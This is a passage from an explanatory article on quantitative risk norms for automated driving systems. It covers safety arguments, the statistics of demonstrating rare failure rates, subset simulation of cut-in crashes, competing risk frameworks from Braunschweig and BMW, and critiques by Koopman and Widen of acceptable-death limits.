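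The case study covers only two kinds of collision. A city street also has cyclists, oncoming traffic and parked cars that hide people, and a response that lowers one risk may raise several others. The simulation shows that the calculation works for a single trade-off, but not whether a car could do it fast enough for all these trade-offs at once.

### What a complete argument would require

Gyllenhammar's doctoral thesis brings this work together. It reviews methods for producing safety evidence and proposes using the ODD to keep specification, testing and operation aligned, so that developers test for the conditions in which the vehicle will drive. It connects the QRN to decisions on the road by giving the ADS an estimate of its ability to avoid each type of loss. Because the method accounts for uncertainty in those estimates, developers can check whether the norm is met even with limited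 data. Gyllenhammar concludes that the method can ensure the ADS takes only decisions "known to fulfil the QRN", but acknowledges several open questions.

This can be called "known" only if many models are right. The 2025 safety argument by Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren sets out what would have to be true. It is part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use. The 2025 argument builds on a 2008 proposal by Andrzej Wardziński. It starts with nine goals and divides some of them further, for a total of 20.

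The argument's top goal is that the ADS is acceptably safe. The argument supports this by showing that the ADS meets the norm statistically and that the norm covers every type of loss in the ODD. Most of the rest concerns the vehicle's "situation awareness", its model of the surroundings and of its own capabilities. This model must be accurate, and its estimates of its own uncertainty must be reliable. The speed and distance constraints calculated from it must satisfy the norm, and the vehicle must stay within them. The models must also remain valid throughout the ODD, and the vehicle must stay inside the ODD.

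A separate checker can apply the constraints by accepting or rejecting each path the planner proposes, or the planner can use them directly while looking for the best path. The checker needs less computing, but the integrated planner could come closer to the best performance the norm allows. In either case, the full risk calculation is too slow to run while driving, so the car needs a fast approximation. The researchers do not specify its design.

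That approximation is one of the research gaps in their list, which affects 11 of the 20 goals. Others include:

- estimating reliably what the sensors, perception system and vehicle can do at a given moment
- detecting anomalies
- building the constraints into the model of the situation
- extending precautionary safety to every relevant type of loss and to a full ADS
- understanding how continuous data collection from the fleet affects safety.

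The first gap looks especially serious. If the perception system overestimates its performance in fog, the calculation will permit too high a speed, and the later steps may not correct the error even if they all work correctly. Anomaly detection might catch some of these cases, but how to achieve it is also unresolved.

The argument lets developers update a model of how often pedestrians appear without redoing the safety work on perception, provided the connections between the parts stay the same. The framework can also include limits on risk in particular situations alongside the fleet-wide norm, which would address the problem of the pedestrian on the highway. However, the researchers attach no evidence to the goals and leave the concrete solutions to future work.

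### Demonstrating very low rates

Even a complete argument needs evidence that dangerous events are rare enough to meet the norm. The rule that Gottschalk and colleagues apply to test driving assumes that events occur independently at a constant rate r, so the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT). This probability falls to 5% when rT is about 3, so ruling out a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour or higher at 95% confidence takes about 300 million hours without an event. A thousand cars driving day and night would need 34 years. If one event occurs, the requirement rises to about 474 million hours. A major software update could also make much of the earlier driving irrelevant.

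Fraunhofer IKS's *Safetronic 2024* (2024) gives a rate of 1.41 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour on German motorways from 2014 to 2019, assuming an average speed of 100 km/h. Showing that an ADS does no worse would take about 21 million hours without a death. Showing that it meets the strictest pedestrian limit used by Krook and colleagues, one impact per billion hours, would take three billion hours without an impact.

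Precautionary safety makes the required rate easier to demonstrate by splitting it into parts. On the 70 km/h urban road, developers can measure from ordinary driving that a pedestrian appears every 10,000 hours. They then have to show that fewer than one of these events in 100,000 ends in an impact above 40 km/h, which takes about 300,000 events without such an impact. Waiting for those events on the road would still take three billion hours. Developers save time only by staging them on a test track or in a simulator, so the quality of the evidence depends on how realistic the staging is.

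Another option is to learn from near misses, which are much more common than crashes. In *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles*, Åsljung used extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that estimates rare extremes from milder observations. The estimates were most credible when Åsljung measured how close a situation came to the point where a collision is unavoidable.

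Simulating rare crashes also takes many runs. The standard Monte Carlo method draws scenarios at random and counts the bad outcomes, so most runs contain no crash. Subset simulation instead works in levels, using the most dangerous scenarios from one level to generate similar ones for the next. If each level keeps the most dangerous tenth, three levels lead to scenarios with a combined probability of one in 1,000.

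*Efficient Injury Risk Assessment for Automated Driving Systems Using Subset Simulation* (Gyllenhammar, Åsljung and colleagues, 2025) adapted subset simulation to estimate several levels of injury at once. Törngren did not co-author it. *On Automated Vehicle Collision Risk Estimation using Threat Metrics in Subset Simulation* (Åsljung, Zandén and colleagues, 2021) had estimated only the risk of collision. The 2025 version ranks scenarios by how much of the available braking the car needs and, if it crashes, by the impact speed.

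The researchers tested it on cut-ins, in which another vehicle moves into the lane ahead. They fitted a statistical model to 12,443 recorded cut-ins and simulated an adaptive cruise control with emergency braking. They limited the system's sensing range to 30 metres to represent a fault. Without this limit, the system failed so rarely that a Monte Carlo comparison would have needed billions of runs.

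| | Subset simulation (average of 36 trials) | Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse, per million cut-ins | 21 | 6.6 |
| Critical injury or worse, per million cut-ins | 2.2 | 0.53 |
| Simulations | 96,389 | 193 million |

Subset simulation needed about 2,000 times fewer runs, and its estimates were of the right order of magnitude. But they were about three and four times too high, and the results varied too little between trials for chance to explain the gap. The method should in theory be unbiased. Gyllenhammar and colleagues suspect that the error comes from the curves that convert impact speed into injury risk, which may be unreliable at very low and very high speeds. Overestimating is safer than underestimating, although it would make a car drive more slowly than necessary. This was only one case study, however, and the method could produce underestimates in another scenario.

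The figures are probabilities per cut-in, so comparing them with an hourly norm also requires an estimate of how often cut-ins happen. The statistical model divides cut-ins into groups, and the figures cover only the most crash-prone group. The simulation assumes perfect sensing within the 30 metres, so it cannot account for a camera failing to recognise a vehicle. It also treats every crash as straight and frontal, and includes no pedestrians or following vehicles.

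Some of the most severe crashes the search found depended on a loophole in the traffic model, which let vehicles start almost directly in front of the car instead of in the next lane. The search can therefore reveal flaws in the traffic model as well as in the car.

Both methods used the same simulator and the same traffic model, so their rough agreement doesn't show that either matches real roads. The Monte Carlo estimate for critical injuries is about one in two million cut-ins, which is too rare to measure directly from 12,443 recordings. The estimate therefore depends on extrapolating the fitted model beyond the cut-ins the researchers observed, and running more simulations from the same model would not make that extrapolation more accurate.

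## How the proposal was received

The papers that applied the norm to driving decisions came largely from the people who proposed it, including Gyllenhammar and Brännström. Krook and colleagues, who explicitly named the norm as the source of their notion of safety, included two people from Zenseact, the company that took over part of Zenuity. The 2026 article by Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and colleagues has three authors from Zenseact, along with Törngren of KTH and Jonas Fredriksson of Chalmers. Warg, who represented RISE in 2020, co-wrote a 2024 paper on choosing acceptance criteria with Fredrik Sandblom of Zenseact and others.

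This is evidence of continued research, but not of commercial adoption. In 2020, Warg and colleagues said they believed the approach suited automated driving systems, and noted that several of them represented companies developing such systems. The later papers contain arguments and simulations, but don't document any vehicle that a company released on the basis of the norm.

Standards have moved in a direction compatible with the norm. Gyllenhammar and colleagues write in their 2025 safety argument that ISO/TS 5083, a 2025 technical specification on the safety of automated driving systems, suggests quantitative risk acceptance criteria but keeps its guidance at a high level to avoid being too restrictive. They call their own approach "in line with" the specification, but that doesn't mean its writers drew on the norm. The numerical criteria could have come from other work. Thomas Kirschbaum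 of Bosch, who contributed to the specification, also co-wrote a framework for managing risk explicitly that doesn't cite the norm.

### Two frameworks that keep the hazard analysis

Nayel Fabian Salem and colleagues from the Technical University of Braunschweig, Bosch, ZF and a Fraunhofer institute published a framework called the *Risk Management Core* in a journal in 2024. They also object that ISO 26262 leaves the accepted risk unstated, but they start from hazards. Developers need a list of hazard sources, a catalogue of scenarios and a set of acceptance criteria. They combine hazards with scenarios, log the resulting hazardous events, and estimate how often each event would cause harm and how severe the harm would be. If the risk is too high, they write safety goals that specify how much a measure must reduce it and how reliably the measure must work. Then they repeat the analysis,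 because a new measure can introduce new risks.

In the paper's example, an ADS has to stop when a pedestrian is near a zebra crossing. A pedestrian steps into the road between the vehicle and the crossing, too far from the crossing for the rule to apply. The vehicle keeps its speed, as its designers specified, and hits the pedestrian.

To estimate the risk, Salem and colleagues imagine 1,000 vans in Berlin, each driving 22 hours a day, for a total of about eight million hours a year. Each van has three near misses a year at crossings, and one in 3,000 of these becomes a fatal collision. The fleet therefore kills one person a year, or 125 per billion hours. For human drivers, they count one pedestrian death at Berlin's crossings from 2006 to 2011, in about 359 million hours of driving a year, which gives 0.46 deaths per billion hours. The fleet's rate is about 270 times higher, so the designers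 have to make the vehicle infer from the traffic situation whether someone intends to cross.

The human figure is uncertain. Salem and colleagues give Berlin's annual mileage as 8.623 million kilometres, a thousandth of what their driving hours imply. Using the printed mileage would raise the accepted rate to 464 per billion hours, and the fleet would pass. A single death is also too little data to estimate the underlying rate precisely, and it could be nearly five times higher at 95% confidence. Even at that rate the fleet would fail by a wide margin, but in a closer case the uncertainty could change the result.

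Under the QRN, this collision would count even if nobody had foreseen it, but engineers couldn't tell from the limit alone that their stopping rule was too narrow. Scenario analysis can reveal that if the scenario is in the catalogue. Salem and colleagues don't claim that the catalogue will be complete, and they leave the risk from missing scenarios outside their framework. The two methods could work together, since Warg and colleagues also want engineers to analyse scenarios once the safety goals exist.

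The safety framework behind BMW's traffic-jam system is closer to the norm in its arithmetic, although Werling and colleagues don't cite the norm either. They require the system's rate at each injury level, multiplied by a safety factor, to stay below the human rate. In their illustration, a billion hours of manual driving lead to 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths, or 150 cases of severe injury or worse. With a safety factor of two, the ADS would have to stay below 75 such cases in the same number of hours.

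Werling and colleagues divide this budget among hazard scenarios, whereas Warg and colleagues divide it among types of incident. Some scenarios are rare enough to accept. In one example, a tree falls just ahead of the car about six times per billion hours, and one in ten of these events causes a severe injury. That uses only 0.6 severe injuries per billion hours of the budget, so the developer designs no response. If the permitted failure rate for an automatic lane change is lower than the planned sensors could achieve, the developer drops the feature. Other scenarios, such as the partly blocked lane, lead to a safety requirement with an ASIL from the ISO table. Developers can shift shares of the budget between scenarios as they learn how well the system performs.

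A scenario missing from the list adds nothing to the total, so the calculated risk may be too low. Werling and colleagues therefore also monitor cars in use. In one example, a team works around the clock to examine every automatic safety stop in the fleet, and the company shuts the system down on stretches of road where unexpected incidents cluster. This can limit the damage from an overlooked scenario, but only after the scenario has started to occur on the road.

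BMW used the framework to develop a product and get it through regulatory approval. This is good evidence that numerical injury budgets can work in practice, at least in motorway traffic jams. It doesn't show that a developer can skip the hazard analysis, because BMW kept it. Werling and colleagues would rather repair ISO 26262 by linking each ASIL to a failure rate and letting developers set the acceptance criterion separately.

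### The objection to stating a number of deaths

Warg and colleagues expected the limits themselves to be controversial, because a developer would essentially be claiming to be "allowed to kill and injure these many persons per operational hour". For example, if a company has 100,000 cars that each drive themselves for 400 hours a year, the fleet drives 40 million hours a year. A limit of 50 deaths per billion hours would permit two deaths a year.

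They reply that current standards already make this judgement implicitly, through the hazard analysis and the integrity levels, and that leaving it implicit can hide weaknesses. Werling and colleagues provide independent support. They infer from the tables in ISO 26262 that the standard tolerates hardware failures at a rate of about ten per billion hours even at ASIL D. They also note that the implicit criterion is the same for every hazard, however many there are. If twenty hazards each just meet it, their combined risk is twenty times that of one, and the standard doesn't require anyone to add up the risks.

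This answers the charge that the norm introduces a tolerance for deaths, but writing the number down could still do harm. Under the norm alone, a developer whose system is already below the limit has no reason to fix a known defect, even if the fix would cost little.

Regulators may well require a developer to reduce a risk further even when its system meets the norm. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) explain that the UK requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable, while the US requires the absence of unreasonable risk. In practice, regulators in both countries mostly ask whether a company could have reduced a particular risk further, and pay less attention to the overall rate of harm. A developer would therefore have to treat the norm as a minimum and keep removing risks that are cheap to remove.

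### Why a low average may not be enough

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, of the University of Miami School of Law, criticise the industry's argument that self-driving cars are safe enough once they cause fewer deaths overall than human drivers. Their paper doesn't discuss the norm. Koopman was the opponent, or external examiner, at Gyllenhammar's doctoral defence in 2025, but that role doesn't show what he thinks of the norm.

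Koopman and Widen consider a net reduction in harm necessary but insufficient, partly because risk can move from one group to another. In an invented example, human drivers cause 60 deaths among car occupants and 40 among pedestrians per billion hours, while an ADS causes 20 and 50. Total deaths fall from 100 to 70, but pedestrians are in more danger. Koopman and Widen give a more extreme case, in which deaths halve but everyone harmed is a child getting on or off a school bus.

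The norm can handle this better than a single average. A developer could limit pedestrian deaths to the human rate of 40, and the ADS in the example would then fail. But as with the allocation of deaths to children, the norm's arithmetic doesn't require such a limit. Gyllenhammar and colleagues argued in 2025 that acceptable safety could include limits on the transfer of harm as well as on harm in specific situations.

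A limit for stopped school buses would be one example. But someone would still have to think of school buses, which brings back some of the listing of situations that Warg and colleagues wanted to avoid.

Negligent driving is harder to capture with a frequency. In another of Koopman and Widen's cases, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but all the remaining ones happen because self-driving cars roll through stop signs. They argue that legal guilt depends on the particular act, so a drunk driver who causes a crash by running a red light is guilty even after 40 years with a perfect record. They want the law to hold a computer driver to the same standard, with the manufacturer responsible.

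The norm would miss much of this behaviour, because a car that runs a red light at an empty junction causes no collision or near miss to count. Warg and colleagues had rejected traffic rules as safety goals, but a developer could still add them to the norm. Gyllenhammar and colleagues likewise want qualitative considerations to complement the numbers. Koopman and Widen ask for "vanishingly small" amounts of negligent driving, so a very strict limit on running red lights would meet part of their demand, though it wouldn't settle who is liable when a car runs one.

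The norm fits Koopman and Widen's view of blame more easily. They describe a robotaxi fleet that other cars hit from behind twice as often as they hit human-driven cars, with the driver behind blamed every time. They want safety figures to include these crashes. The norm would count them, because its incident types don't depend on who is at fault. BMW's framework leaves out crashes that other road users cause and the system cannot prevent.

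Hourly limits also don't distinguish between isolated crashes and clusters of crashes. Many cars in a fleet run the same software, so a faulty update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company withdrew it. A power cut that disables traffic lights could have a similar effect. Koopman and Widen warn that such events could invalidate forecasts that treat failures as independent. Fifty deaths in one night would count the same against the norm's limits as fifty spread over several years, though the public would probably react very differently.

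Their criteria for acceptable safety also include conformance to industry standards, and they name ISO 26262 as a candidate. Warg and colleagues present the norm as a tailoring of ISO 26262, but it would replace the standard's hazard analysis. An assessor might not accept so large a change, so a developer has a practical reason to keep a hazard analysis even when using numerical limits.

Waymo, for example, combined several kinds of test in its 2025 approval criteria. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, by Favaro, Schnelle and colleagues, treats the decision to release a system as an assessment of the remaining risk and lists 12 readiness criteria, which cover cybersecurity as well as system safety. Cybersecurity is a good reason to have more than one criterion, because a low crash rate so far is weak evidence of what an attacker could do to the whole fleet.

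A broad list doesn't by itself give engineers a limit to design for. Gyllenhammar and colleagues make the related complaint that the partial safety cases published by Waymo and another developer, Aurora, are too vague to apply directly.

### Who should set the limits

Warg and colleagues left the values open. They expected society and customers to determine the most risk they would accept, and the state of the art in industry and research to limit what a developer could claim. Sandblom, Warg and their co-authors returned to the choice of criteria in 2024. Salem and colleagues also regard that choice as a matter for negotiation in society and leave it outside their framework.

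Manufacturers need acceptance criteria before that negotiation is finished. Salem and colleagues quote a 2022 EU regulation under which the manufacturer "shall define the acceptance criteria", so the company that gains most from a loose limit has to propose the limit. The meaning of harm is also open to dispute, because the standards focus on physical injury while some of the people affected may also care about property damage. The norm can include both, but somebody has to decide how much of each to allow.

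A German government ethics commission recommended in 2017 that automated systems should cause less harm than human driving, and Koopman and Widen report that the German car industry in particular has followed this principle. But human driving isn't a neutral benchmark, because its death rate depends on which roads and cars are included. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile differs by a factor of about five between the safest and most dangerous types of road. Newer cars also have safety equipment that many older ones lack. If a self-driving car beats the average only because it has automatic emergency braking, the computer driver might still be worse than a person driving the same car.

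There is also no agreement on how much better than a human driver an ADS should be. Koopman and Widen cite a report by the research organisation RAND that popularised the idea of deploying the technology once it is 10% safer. They also cite a study by Liu and colleagues, which found that people might tolerate a system four to five times as safe as a human driver, but that broad acceptance would take a hundredfold improvement. For the German motorway rate of 141 deaths per billion hours, these standards give very different limits:

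| Standard | Deaths allowed per billion hours |
|---|---|
| 10% safer | 127 |
| Four to five times as safe | 28 to 35 |
| A hundred times as safe | 1.4 |

The norm works with any of these values, but the strictest is about 90 times lower than the loosest. Showing that a system meets the strictest value through driving alone would therefore take about 90 times as many hours without a death.
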